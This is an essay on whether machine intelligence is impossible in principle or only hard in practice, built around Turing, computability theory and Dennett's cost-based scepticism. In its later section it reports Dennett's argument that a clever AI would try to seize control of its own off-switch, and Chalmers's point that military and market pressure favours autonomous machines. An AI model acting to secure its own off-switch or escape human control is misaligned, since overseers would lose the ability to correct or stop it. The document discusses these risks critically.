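# Is Machine Intelligence Impossible in Principle or Only Difficult in Practice?

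## What "impossible in principle" and "merely difficult" mean for machines

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people do by thinking, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or learning a trade. Philosophers and scientists have disagreed about how far the attempt can go since the first electronic computers. Some think computers will never have certain features of human minds, such as mathematical insight, understanding or common sense. Others see no reason in principle why a machine could not have the full range of human intellectual abilities, though they may doubt that anyone will build one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for example, thought such a machine was possible in principle but too costly to expect. Sceptics of both kinds may predict that it will not happen, but for different reasons.

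A barrier is principled if no amount of time, money or skill would let a given kind of machine do something. A difficulty is practical if more resources or better ideas could remove it. For example, a laptop might need decades to do a job that a supercomputer finishes in minutes, but it could do the job given enough time. A calculator cannot do some of a laptop's work "even in principle", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) puts it, so giving it more time would not help.

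### Turing's objections and the Dartmouth conjecture

The English mathematician Alan Turing gave the dispute its modern form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to argue about, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked whether there are "imaginable computers which would do well" at this game, leaving aside how the computers of 1950 would perform. Separately, he predicted that in about fifty years a machine with storage for about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking correctly after five minutes.

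Turing then answered nine objections. He barely treated two of them as arguments: that God gives souls only to human beings, and that thinking machines would be too dreadful to contemplate. He replied to the first that an omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant or a machine. The mathematical objection starts from theorems showing that any particular digital computer must fail on certain questions. Turing's short answer was that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. He answered the objection that a machine would feel nothing by pointing out that we also have only other people's conduct to tell us whether they feel anything.

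Turing next considered a list of things that a machine would supposedly never do, such as be kind, have a sense of humour or learn from experience. He attributed these claims to hasty induction. People had seen thousands of machines, all built for one narrow purpose and nearly all with tiny memories, and had concluded that machines must be like that. Ada Lovelace made a more specific objection in 1842, writing that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, could do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, and that the teacher of a learning machine would often have little idea what was happening inside it.

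One remaining objection rests on the fact that nerves do not work in separate steps like a digital computer. Another rests on the fact that no rule book covers everything a person may have to do, such as how to respond if the red and green traffic lights come on together. Turing agreed that no such book exists, but argued that laws of nature may still govern what people do, and that only those laws would matter to someone building an imitation. The last objection was telepathy. Turing considered the statistical evidence for it overwhelming, thought the argument quite strong, and proposed putting the players in a telepathy-proof room.

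If the replies succeed, they remove reasons for saying no but give no reason for saying yes. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature".

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) based their plan on what they called a conjecture, that people can "in principle" describe every feature of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. The proposal went to the Rockefeller Foundation, and an eight-week workshop followed at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. UMBC's *70 years ago today, the term Artificial Intelligence was first introduced* (2025) identifies the proposal as the first use of the name. The conjecture joins two claims that later critics attacked separately, that intelligence can be fully described and that a machine could then reproduce it. McCarthy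 and colleagues also wrote that the computers of the time might be too slow and too small, but that the major obstacle in practice was that people did not know how to write the programs.

### What computers can compute, and at what cost

Much of the later argument depends on results from the 1930s about calculation. A "computer" then was a clerk who did calculations by following rules. Logicians call a procedure an effective method if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, reaches its result in a finite number of steps, and requires no insight from the person who follows it with pencil and paper. Long multiplication is an example.

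In 1936 Turing described an imaginary device that does the clerk's work. A Turing machine has a paper tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table fixes what the scanner writes, which way the tape moves and which state comes next. Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, which takes a description of any other Turing machine on its tape and then imitates it. Modern digital computers are, in outline, universal machines with limited memory, which is why one laptop can run both a chess program and payroll software.

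According to the Church–Turing thesis, which the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently of Turing, a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person could calculate by an effective method. A problem is computable if a Turing machine could solve it given unlimited time and memory. Turing thought the thesis could not be proved mathematically because it connects an everyday notion with an exact one. The main evidence for it is that several very different definitions of effective calculation all picked out the same set of problems.

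Some problems fall outside that set. The standard example is the halting problem, which Martin Davis formulated in the early 1950s. The task is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If a program H could always decide this correctly, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs for ever if H's output is "stops", and it stops if H's output is "runs for ever". H is wrong either way, so no such H exists.

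The Church–Turing thesis concerns what a human clerk can do by rote, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023). The entry rejects the common reading that no machine of any kind could outdo a Turing machine, because a machine might conceivably work differently from the clerk. Whether physics allows a machine that outdoes a Turing machine is still disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* reports that some theorists think it does, while the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a stronger, physical claim, holds that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system.

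A computable problem can still be impossible to solve in practice. A clerk can test whether a logical formula is always true by writing out a table with one row for every combination of "true" and "false" among its variables. Ten variables need 1,024 rows. Three hundred need about 2 × 10^90, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computable problem is intractable if the resources it needs grow so fast with its size that no real machine could supply them.

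Computational complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) explains that the class P contains the problems a machine can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains those for which a machine can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. These measures usually describe the worst case. A problem that is intractable in general may have many easy instances, and an approximate answer may be quick to compute even when the exact one is not. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, argues that philosophers have absorbed the theory of what is computable but neglected the theory of what resources computation requires.

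Ignoring limits on time and computing power can make the possibility of AI look trivial. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig point out in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their standard textbook, that a computer with *k* bits of storage can hold only 2^*k* different programs, so one could find the best program for it by listing and testing them all. Nobody could do this for a computer of useful size.

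### Grades of impossibility

"Impossible" covers obstacles of very different strength. The strongest is contradiction, as in Turing's example of making one equal to two, which even theologians do not expect God to do.

A slightly weaker kind of impossibility is conflict with physical law. Logicians have described an accelerating Turing machine, which performs its first operation in one unit of time, its second in half a unit, its third in a quarter, and so on, completing infinitely many operations in two units. Such a machine could solve the halting problem for ordinary Turing machines. The description contains no contradiction, but a scanner that crosses equal squares in ever shorter times would eventually have to move faster than light.

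The halting problem is an example of the uncomputable. No Turing machine can solve it, whatever its speed and memory, though this result applies only to that kind of machine. Testing the formula with three hundred variables by writing out its truth table is an example of the intractable.

A task may also be tractable but take too much work. Turing thought a billion digits would be enough for a program to play his game. About sixty programmers, each writing a thousand digits a day by hand, could finish it in fifty years of steady work, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He looked for a faster way, and suggested writing a simple program that could learn, like a child's mind, and then educating it. The weakest obstacle is that nobody has a reason to do something that could perhaps be done. Turing wrote that a machine might conceivably enjoy strawberries and cream, but that any attempt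 to make one do so would be "idiotic".

Contradiction, physical law and uncomputability are barriers in principle, though uncomputability is one only for machines equivalent to Turing machines. Expense and pointlessness are practical barriers. Intractability is harder to classify. A machine with unlimited time would finish an intractable task, so a logician will call the task possible, but no one could provide enough time, so an engineer may fairly call it impossible. The engineer's verdict can change if someone finds a faster method or accepts an approximate answer, but neither would make the halting problem solvable.

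### Four claims of different scope

Claims about the limits of AI also differ in how many machines they cover. The widest claim is that no artefact could have a given feature of mind. The theological objection is of this sort, since it applies whatever the machine's material or design. The word "artefact" needs some care, because Turing foresaw that biologists might one day rear a complete person from a single skin cell, and he did not want to count that as building a thinking machine.

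A narrower claim is that no digital computer could have the feature. The mathematical objection supports only this claim, because its theorems concern Turing machines and their equivalents. Someone could accept the objection and still expect, without contradiction, that a device working on other physical principles would have the feature.

A still narrower claim is that no system built by present methods could do it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called his 1972 attack on AI *What Computers Can't Do*, but Russell and Norvig read his argument as applying to one way of programming, in which a system reasons from explicit facts and rules. They suggest that a more accurate title would be *What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do*.

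Finally, one may claim only that nobody will build such a machine soon. The physicist Douglas Hartree separated this claim from the others when he discussed Lovelace's remark in 1949. He wrote that the machines built or planned at the time did not seem able to think for themselves, and that whether a machine could do so in principle was "a stimulating and exciting question".

If no artefact can do something, then no digital computer can, and none will do it next year. The converse does not hold. Decades of failure with one method are evidence against that method and perhaps against early success, but they are little evidence about computers in general. One working machine would refute all four claims if it were a digital computer built soon and by present methods.

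### Intelligent performance and consciousness

So far, "doing what a mind does" has meant performing tasks such as answering questions, proving theorems and planning, which is different from having phenomenal consciousness. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) use the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase to define phenomenal consciousness as there being "something it is like" to be a system. Their examples are the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate.

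Something that prevents a machine from being conscious need not limit its performance. Integrated information theory, one of the best-known scientific theories of consciousness, ties consciousness to a quantity Φ (phi), which measures how far the parts of a system act on one another as a single whole. Φ is zero in a network whose signals never loop back, but Campero and colleagues note that such a network can reproduce any input–output function. If the theory is right, a machine could give the same answers as a person and have no experience at all. A limit on performance doesn't rule out experience either. A newborn baby would do badly at Turing's game, but few people doubt that it can feel pain.

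Turing kept the question of what a machine can do apart from the question of whether it feels anything, though the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson pressed him to join them. Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it has written it. Turing replied that, on the strictest reading, only the machine could know whether it met this standard, and that we could not know whether other people met it either. Instead, we follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He supposed that Jefferson would accept that a machine thinks if it could discuss its own sonnet sensibly, for instance by explaining why "a winter's day" could not replace "a summer's day". This works well as a defence of the game as a test of performance, but it does not show that the machine would feel anything. Turing said that he saw some mystery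 in consciousness but did not need to solve it to answer his question.

In the usual terms, as Russell and Norvig give them, the weak AI hypothesis is that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and the strong AI hypothesis is that machines that do so really think. This sense of "strong AI" goes back to the philosopher John Searle and concerns whether machines have minds, not how capable they are. Some later writers use the phrase for any machine as capable as a person.

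### Sorting the objections

Andres Campero, Derek Shiller, Jaan Aru and Jonathan Simon apply similar distinctions to consciousness in digital AI. They sort fourteen objections in two ways. One is by the level at which the objection applies, using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr. An objection may concern what a system computes (which outputs it gives for which inputs), the algorithm it uses, or the physical material that runs the algorithm. Two sorting programs that put the same list into the same order by different steps have the same inputs and outputs but differ at the level of algorithm.

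Objections are also classified by force. Degree 1 objections count against computational functionalism, the view that computational organisation determines consciousness, but do not directly rule out a conscious digital machine. Under degree 2, the right organisation may be enough for consciousness, but there are serious practical obstacles to achieving it on digital hardware. Degree 3 is the claim that a digital machine can never be conscious.

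| Level | Degree 1: against functionalism only | Degree 2: practical obstacle | Degree 3: strictly impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | none | Consciousness is computable but intractable | Minds grasp truths that no formal system proves; minds depend on chaotic coupling with the world |
| Algorithm | Architecture matters; physical timing matters | Representations need a user to interpret them | Analog processing is necessary |
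| Physical make-up | Computation depends on what a system would have done, experience only on what it does; life is fundamental; quantum effects matter | Biological complexity | Causal structure (integrated information theory); a computer sliced in two would double one experience; electromagnetic fields |

Only six of the fourteen objections are claims of strict impossibility. The count doesn't show which objections are sound, and Campero and colleagues disagree among themselves about that. They also stress that an objection can move from one degree to another. The quantum objection belongs under degree 1 if a quantum computer counts as digital and probably under degree 3 if it does not. The scheme deals only with consciousness, but under it an objector has to specify how strong a claim is and what it is about, and that requirement applies just as well to arguments about intelligence.

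Whether the objection from analog processing concerns principle or practice can depend on how it is worded. An analog device represents a quantity by a physical magnitude that rises and falls with it, as the column of mercury in a thermometer does with temperature, while a digital device uses numerals. Brains seem to rely on analog features such as the exact timing of nerve impulses. If a critic says that digital machines would need enormous effort to imitate these features closely enough, that is a practical difficulty, and a close digital approximation might overcome it.

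If the critic instead says that the brain computes something no digital computer can, the barrier is one of principle. Pour-El and Richards give this claim some mathematical support, having proved that certain differential equations have solutions that discrete systems cannot compute. But Campero and colleagues observe that nobody has yet shown that brains compute anything of the kind, or that consciousness would need it if they did. A critic can also drop the appeal to uncomputability and hold that consciousness requires analog processing as such, whatever is computed. Then even a perfect digital imitation would not be conscious, and better approximation would not help.

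The same premise is a much weaker argument against intelligent performance. Turing considered a differential analyser, an analog calculating machine, taking part in his imitation game. A digital computer could not predict its exact answers, but it could give answers of the right sort. If asked for the value of π, it might choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely, and the interrogator would have great difficulty telling the two machines apart. Even in its strictest form, the analog objection applies only to digital machines. Campero and colleagues point out that it leaves open neuromorphic AI, which runs on hardware that imitates the physical workings of nerve cells.

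## Dennett's view: possible in principle, but too costly to expect

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University who died in April 2024, made his case in two overlapping papers from 1994. The papers are more about consciousness than intelligence.

Dennett (1994), in *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, starts from the claim that "we are a sort of robot ourselves". He means that a human being is a very complicated physical mechanism that controls and maintains itself, designed by natural selection and working by the same principles as digestion or tissue repair. People are conscious, so at least one kind of mechanism is conscious, and a conscious machine, unlike a perpetual motion machine, would not break the laws of nature. Someone who thinks that people are more than physical mechanisms will reject the premise. Even if the premise is true, the argument shows only that some physical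 system can be conscious, not that one made of silicon chips can be.

In *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot* (1994), the version he wrote for the Royal Society, Dennett called it unlikely that anyone would ever make a robot conscious in just the way people are. He thought the prediction less interesting than the reasons for it, which might be deep, if such a robot is impossible in principle, or trivial, if it would cost too much. His own reasons were of the trivial kind. He wrote that nobody will ever build a gall bladder out of atoms, though hardly anyone doubts that a gall bladder is an assembly of atoms. He then asked whether a conscious robot could likewise be an assembly of chips, wires, motors and cameras, or whether any such assembly would lack some special ingredient.

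### Four reasons for thinking a conscious robot impossible

Dennett considers four reasons for saying something would be missing. They are nested, so someone who gives one up can fall back on the next.

Dualists hold that consciousness needs an immaterial mind, which a wholly material robot cannot have. Dennett rejects this. Magnetism and reproduction once seemed supernatural, and science has explained both in physical terms, so he sees no reason why the brain should be the one complex object with a link to another realm. He also mentions the old problem of how an immaterial mind and a physical brain could affect each other. The first argument generalizes from past successes, so a dualist can reply that consciousness is the exception. The second is harder to answer because the dualist has to explain how the link works.

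Someone who accepts that the mind is physical may still hold that only organic matter can be conscious. Dennett replies that biochemists have explained the powers of organic compounds mechanically, so other materials could in principle reproduce them at some scale. He concedes that the speed and compactness of the brain's chemistry might be impossible to match in other materials, though he thinks this unlikely. If so, a robot with no organic parts might be too ungainly to do something that consciousness requires, but its builders could use organic parts. He imagines a team that gives its robot artificial muscles because motor noise would interfere with its hearing. Dennett says this would be cheating only if building a conscious robot were a contest with rules about materials.

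A third view is that only something born, not manufactured, can be conscious. Dennett calls this "origin chauvinism". He argues that a perfect imitation of a fine wine is as good as the original, even if the law rightly reserves the name for the original producer. Likewise, an atom-for-atom copy of a person might have no claim to that person's belongings, but he thinks it preposterous to deny that the copy would be conscious. He concedes that some kind of history may be the only practical way to do the design work. Building a complete conscious adult might be far too much work, and it might be vastly easier to build an infant robot that is not yet conscious and let it grow up.

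Dennett compared this with Steven Spielberg's film *Schindler's List*. Every frame of the film is a grid of grey dots, and a computer can in principle produce any such grid, so someone could in principle have made the film without actors. In practice it was much easier to use actors and let the cameras pick up the detail. The film is also many orders of magnitude simpler than a conscious being, and it does not have to respond to anyone. Dennett thought that roboticists who had claimed they could build a conscious robot "by hand" were exaggerating as badly as if Walt Disney had promised a cartoon that nobody could tell from live action. The computer animators of 1994 couldn't do that either, though "perhaps only for the time being". That qualification makes his verdict depend on the tools available at the time.

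The fourth reason is complexity. A human body has trillions of parts, counting large molecules, and a single cell contains machinery that engineers cannot yet build. If consciousness needs all of this, making one conscious robot would take more than all the planet's scientific and engineering resources for millennia, and Dennett asks who would pay for it. He accepts this as a defensible ground for doubting that conscious robots will ever exist, but finds it scientifically boring because it would make consciousness expensive without making it special. He also doubts that consciousness needs so much complexity, because simple parts can often do the work of complicated ones. An artificial heart valve works very well and is far simpler than a natural one. If engineers can make a crude substitute for an eye, they may be able to make one for the optic nerve, and so on inwards. Searle and others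 think that some part along the way would have no substitute, which Dennett finds most improbable.

The second complaint also counts against Dennett's own forecast. If simple parts can replace complicated ones, nobody has to copy the brain's trillions of parts, and his enormous cost estimate no longer follows. The gall bladder example has the same weakness. Assembling one atom by atom is hopeless, but an engineer who wanted something to store bile would not build it that way. Dennett is left with the claim that an artificial brain is "just much, much harder" to make than an artificial heart, and he gives no figure for how much harder.

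### The Cog project

When Dennett wrote the papers, he belonged to a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that was trying to build a robot with an infancy, a humanoid called Cog. Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein led the team. According to Dennett, they wanted a machine that could deal with people in real time, take care of itself, and tell its designers things about its own workings that they could hardly discover by inspection. He said they were not aiming to make it conscious.

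Cog was the size of an adult, with two arms and a movable head and torso, but no legs. Its eyes could shift their gaze about three times a second, compared with four or five times for a person. Its computer had 64 processors working in parallel, each roughly equivalent to a Macintosh II with one megabyte of memory. The designers planned to build in some features, such as alarm signals to stop Cog from damaging itself and software that made faces stand out from the background. Cog was supposed to learn much of the rest, including some language, by spending hours with people. The team could then copy what it had learned into an improved successor, Cog-II, a shortcut that biological evolution doesn't have.

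The project depended on several uncertain assumptions. One was that this hardware could control human-like movement at human speed. Dennett wrote that if the estimate was too optimistic by even a factor of ten, the whole project would be "forlorn". Another was that a robot could learn the facts it needed by acting in the world. A machine that deals with people on their own terms needs millions of facts, perhaps billions, and Douglas Lenat's team on the Cyc project was entering them by hand.

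Sceptics such as Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had argued that having a real body is crucial. Dennett agreed in part, for a practical reason. He thought designers who work only with simulations tend to overlook the hardest problems, such as camera eyes that drift out of alignment as they wear. He did not think a body supplies a vital ingredient that a simulation lacks.

Dennett also hoped that Cog would change some philosophical arguments. One common objection to AI is that a program's symbols do not refer to anything, so "Chicago" in a database has no connection with the city. Any symbols in Cog would be connected to its surroundings in the same sort of way as a child's words are, and the objection would become a practical problem for the team to solve. The philosopher John Haugeland had objected that nothing matters to a traditional AI program. Cog would have built-in preferences that events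 could satisfy or frustrate, and Dennett argued that most of the burden of proof would then fall on anyone who said that nothing mattered to it. He also predicted that if Cog ever learned to hold a sensible conversation, its own reports might be as good a source of information about what was happening inside it as the team's monitors.

Cog did not get that far. Joanna Bryson, who worked on it from 1993 to 1995, wrote in *The attentional spotlight* that the project had "never yet come near" what the team had hoped to do in testing Dennett's ideas. Dennett told Big Think in 2009 that "we sort of knew we weren't going to succeed", and that the point was to learn what such a machine would need. He had sounded more hopeful in 1994, when he wrote that the team might discover what is sufficient for higher thought in general, and maybe even for a kind of consciousness that would satisfy the sceptics.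 Cog's shortfall is weak evidence about machines in general, because its processors had only 64 megabytes of memory in total, and Dennett had admitted from the start that it had "a tiny brain".

In the end, people's reactions to Cog struck Dennett most. Cog's eyes followed visitors across the room. Its arm was clamped to a bench when one of his teaching assistants shook its hand. She had expected the movement to be clunky, found it smooth, and screamed "It's alive!" Some MIT students met to discuss what moral obligations people might have to Cog. Dennett told these stories in a 2019 debate, transcribed in Brockman's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019), and added that Cog had never been "within a country mile of being conscious".

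### Robotic birds and artificial colleagues

Dennett gave the simplest form of the economic argument in the Big Think interview. He imagined a robotic bird that weighs three or four ounces, flies around a room, catches flies and lands on a twig. He thought it possible in principle, but said that it would cost much more than sending people to the Moon and would teach us little, because researchers can study flight and navigation separately. There are already plenty of real birds, and people who want a small flying machine for surveillance can build a "quasi bird" that does the job without copying a bird perfectly.

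People sometimes pay enormous sums, as they did for the Moon landings, so a high cost is not enough to show that they won't build something. Dennett also needs the benefit to be low, a condition missing from the gall bladder example. He argues that the benefit is low because the natural thing is plentiful and a cheap partial imitation is good enough for most purposes.

Dennett's *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), which *WIRED* adapted from his essay "What Can We Do?", applies the same reasoning to AI. He uses "strong AI" to mean general artificial intelligence, which is not Searle's sense, and calls it "possible in principle but not desirable". He illustrated how far off it was with Watson, the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* Watson took many person-centuries of work to build and used thousands of times more energy than a human brain, and the organisers still had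 to revise the rules so that it could compete. Dennett called IBM's advertisements misleading because they suggested that Watson could hold a general conversation. He wrote that turning it into a believable all-round agent would be like turning a hand calculator into Watson.

In much of the essay, Dennett argues that nobody should want such an agent. The world already has more than enough conscious agents, since it has people, and people need machines to be tools, which have no rights and no feelings to hurt. An artificial agent would also be hard to hold responsible for anything. Dennett once asked students at Tufts to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. The robot would have to understand the clauses and also have something to lose if it broke its word. Prison would hardly bother it, and taking it apart would not kill it if someone had kept its software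 and data. He concluded that such a robot, like Superman, is too invulnerable to make a credible promise.

The argument depends on how the machine is designed. Dennett says that artificial agents would not share our vulnerability "without special provision". An engineer might therefore be able to make that provision, though Dennett expected a clever machine to find ways around it. In the meantime, he wanted the law to distinguish tools from colleagues. He proposed licensing the operators of powerful AI systems, as governments license pharmacists and crane operators, and imposing heavy penalties on manufacturers who overlook flaws in their products.

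### The debate with David Chalmers

On 9 March 2019, Dennett and David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, debated in Brooklyn whether superintelligence is impossible. In the transcript that Brockman published, Chalmers argued that it is possible. He did not expect machines to reach general human intelligence within twenty years but thought they might this century, and machines that could design better machines might then go far beyond it. Dennett said he disagreed with almost none of this, though he would put the emphasis elsewhere.

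Dennett compared many imagined AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible to build but which nobody will build even in a thousand years, because it would cost too much and would be foolish. He thought conscious AI was possible in principle, with "absolutely no secret ingredients", "but we're not going to see it". He put Watson at "a fraction of one percent" of an intelligent, conscious AI. He said that making it into an autonomous agent would take many more person-centuries, and that nobody yet knew how to do it. He also stressed the complexity of brains, which have some 86 billion neurons and even more cells around them that perhaps play an important role.

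The figure for Watson was a guess, and it measured progress along only one route. Chalmers pointed out that Watson was basically an exercise in knowledge engineering, in which people give a system many facts and good ways to apply them. People in 2019 were excited about machine learning, in which a system improves through training. Dennett agreed that this had produced wonderful pattern-finders, but said that nobody had made them into anything like an agent with its own goals. He saw two ways of trying. Engineers could install goals from the top down, which he thought brittle and much harder than people suppose. Or they could let the systems learn and evolve, but then they would not control how much autonomy the systems ended up with.

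The two philosophers disagreed most about whether people would be content to keep AI as a tool. Dennett imagined the machine giving advice and a person acting on it, as a driver follows directions from Google Maps. Chalmers called this "a beautiful vision" but doubted it was realistic. Tesla's cars at first only showed the driver a route, but the company later added a button that let the car follow it, though not on ordinary city streets. Armies might begin with systems that advise soldiers about targets, but in a serious conflict they would find it hard not to let a much faster machine fire the weapons. Stock traders have a similar motive to remove the slow human step. When Chalmers asked people at West Point, the US military academy, whether superintelligence should be prevented, they said no, because they would rather have an American one than a Chinese one.

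Dennett called this a real and important issue. He said that people do not want fully autonomous machines, and that if market pressure makes them inevitable, "we're in for a very bad future indeed". That is a reason to fear such machines, but it does not answer Chalmers's point that people with strong incentives may build them anyway.

Dennett and Chalmers also meant different things by autonomy. Dennett treated it as another word for free will. Chalmers called a system autonomous if it has a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them, and he was not sure that this required consciousness. Brockman read out a question from Stuart Russell, the textbook author, who asked whether there was a middle ground between tools and conscious beings, where programs pursue goals in the real world with any degree of competence but are not conscious. Dennett agreed that there can be very intelligent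 systems that are "not conscious in any interesting way".

### Counterfeit people and language models

Four years later, Dennett worried mainly about machines that only seem to be people. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an article for *The Atlantic*, Dennett (2023) wrote that AI had let anyone create fake people who pass for real online. He called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He argued that they would destroy the trust on which conversation and democracy depend, much as counterfeit money destroys trust in a currency. Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023) also reports that he was more concerned about trust than about jobs.

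The danger comes from a habit Dennett had studied for decades. People treat anything that talks sensibly as having beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do, which he called taking the "intentional stance". Even experts find this almost impossible to resist, so whoever controls such a system can hold people's attention and play on their fears. The systems can also multiply, and those best at manipulating people will spread.

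Dennett wanted governments to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them on, with penalties that might include life imprisonment for executives. He also wanted AI companies to put a digital watermark in what their systems produce, like the pattern on banknotes that stops scanners from copying them.

Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, was struck by how scathing Dennett had been about the "AI community", which included many of his admirers. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* suggests that part of Dennett's unease may have been personal, because Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel had used a language model to imitate him in a project called DigiDan.

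Some readers thought that Dennett's own philosophy left him no grounds for complaint. In the comments on *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, one asked what he could say to a person who finds it useful to treat these machines as if they were real. If usefulness is the test for having beliefs, it is not obvious what makes the machines counterfeit. Another commenter replied that Dennett had never equated being a person with fitting the intentional stance. On his theory, the stance could work equally well for two systems even if only one were conscious. This reply seems right, and Dennett could consistently believe that a chatbot has some beliefs and still want to forbid it to pose as a human.

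The warning is also consistent with his earlier view. He had already learned from Cog how easily people are fooled, and in 2019 he had called human-like touches on AI products false advertising. Cheap counterfeits don't show that a real artificial person would be cheap, but they do suggest that he was an unreliable judge of how far off some abilities were. In 2019 he treated Watson's poor conversation as one sign of how far there was to go, and by 2023 he thought that anybody could make a machine that would pass for a person online.

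A few weeks before his death, Dennett discussed large language models with the physicist Brian Keating in Into the Impossible's *Dan Dennett* (2024). He said that brains are computers but very unlike digital ones. No two neurons are exactly alike, and each has to work to stay alive, whereas the parts of a computer are identical and get their power from a plug. He thought a digital machine could still simulate a brain in principle, but doing so would take a lot of time and energy, and he called language models "incredible energy hogs" compared with brains. He also dismissed Roger Penrose's argument that the mind is not algorithmic.

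Keating asked whether AI could ever come up with truly new laws of physics, and Dennett said he could imagine it. He described all discovery as generating ideas and then testing them. He thought language models might be a good source of ideas that would never occur to a person, and AI systems could do some of the testing too, although people would still rely on human testers.

Dennett's emphasis on autonomy had changed since the debate. In 2019 he had stressed how much work it would take to get from existing systems to an autonomous agent. Now he said that people should not give AIs "the autonomy they could have", because that would make them dangerous. He asked people to imagine that someone else controlled their on/off switch. Getting control of it would become one of their highest priorities, he argued, and a very clever machine in the same position would probably succeed. The Spectator's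 *Daniel Dennett's last interview* (2024) appeared eight days after he died, with a headline giving his warning that AI could signal the end of human civilisation.

### How far the economic argument reaches

Economic reasons weaken when costs fall or investment rises. The Atlantic will stay about as wide as it is, but computing gets cheaper as hardware and methods improve, and companies now spend far more on AI than anyone did in 1994. Dennett's unit of effort, the person-century, is smaller than it sounds, since a thousand engineers put in ten of them every year. He also said that nobody knew how to turn a system like Watson into an agent. This is a practical difficulty too, but we can't predict from cost estimates when someone will solve it.

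The bridge is also a poor comparison because half a bridge across the Atlantic is useless, so someone would have to pay for nearly all of it before getting anything back. A partly developed AI system can be sold, and the income from better speech recognition or driver assistance can help pay for the next improvement, so nobody ever has to decide to buy the whole thing. The robotic bird is a closer match, because quasi birds can also be sold and their makers can stop once the product is good enough. Whether AI developers will stop depends on whether extra capability and independence eventually stop being profitable. In Chalmers's examples from war and finance, each side gains by being faster than the other, so the incentive to keep improving may not run out.

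Most of Dennett's reasons also concern conscious, human-like agents and have little bearing on machines that are merely capable. There are already plenty of conscious people, but that is no argument against building a machine that can do their work without being conscious. A machine that could not keep a promise might still be an excellent mathematician. The gall bladder and the bird are examples of copying a natural thing in detail, which is unnecessary if another design has the same abilities. His case therefore gives only limited support to the forecast that nobody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do about the full range of intellectual work that people do.

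Dennett did, however, think that intelligence and consciousness are connected. In the debate with Chalmers, he said that human consciousness is distinguished by the ability to examine one's own inner states, then to examine that examination, and so on indefinitely. He also said that we need this ability to deal intelligently with new problems for which neither instinct nor training has prepared us. If he was right, a machine with the full range of human intelligence would need it too, so building AGI would involve some of the cost of building a conscious machine.

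But if consciousness consists of abilities that are useful for solving problems, companies may pay for those abilities one at a time, and developers might produce consciousness without intending to. Russell had asked whether consciousness would "necessarily creep in" as programs became more competent, and how to avoid it. Dennett replied that programs can do a good deal of reasoning about causes unconsciously. His reply concerns particular techniques and leaves open whether consciousness would arise in a machine as versatile as a person.

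Dennett predicted that nobody would build a conscious artificial agent, and he also argued that nobody should. The prediction depends on evidence about costs and incentives, while his objection to building one rests on arguments about responsibility, trust and control. The prediction can weaken the case for a ban, since nobody needs a law against something that is far too expensive to do. In his last interviews Dennett relied much more on the objection. Chalmers's point about incentives weakens the prediction but not the objection, and a ban matters more if people are likely to build such agents.

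## The case that no barrier exists

In the 2019 debate that Brockman transcribed, Dennett repeated a joke about philosophers who know that something is possible in practice but are still trying to work out whether it is possible in principle. With machine intelligence, the arguments about principle came first. Several arguments support its possibility, but they establish different things. One shows only that intelligence is compatible with physics. Others show that a suitable program exists somewhere among all possible programs. Chalmers goes further in two arguments, concluding that people will build an intelligent machine unless something stops them.

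### From brains to computers

The simplest argument starts from the fact that intelligence already exists.

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. The human brain produces intelligence.
3. So at least one physical system can produce intelligence.

Dennett's case for conscious robots had the same form and the same gap, since its premises don't cover other materials. Diamonds are physical objects too, but nobody can make one out of lead. The argument refutes the view that intelligence as such would break the laws of nature, but it leaves open whether a digital computer is the right kind of physical system.

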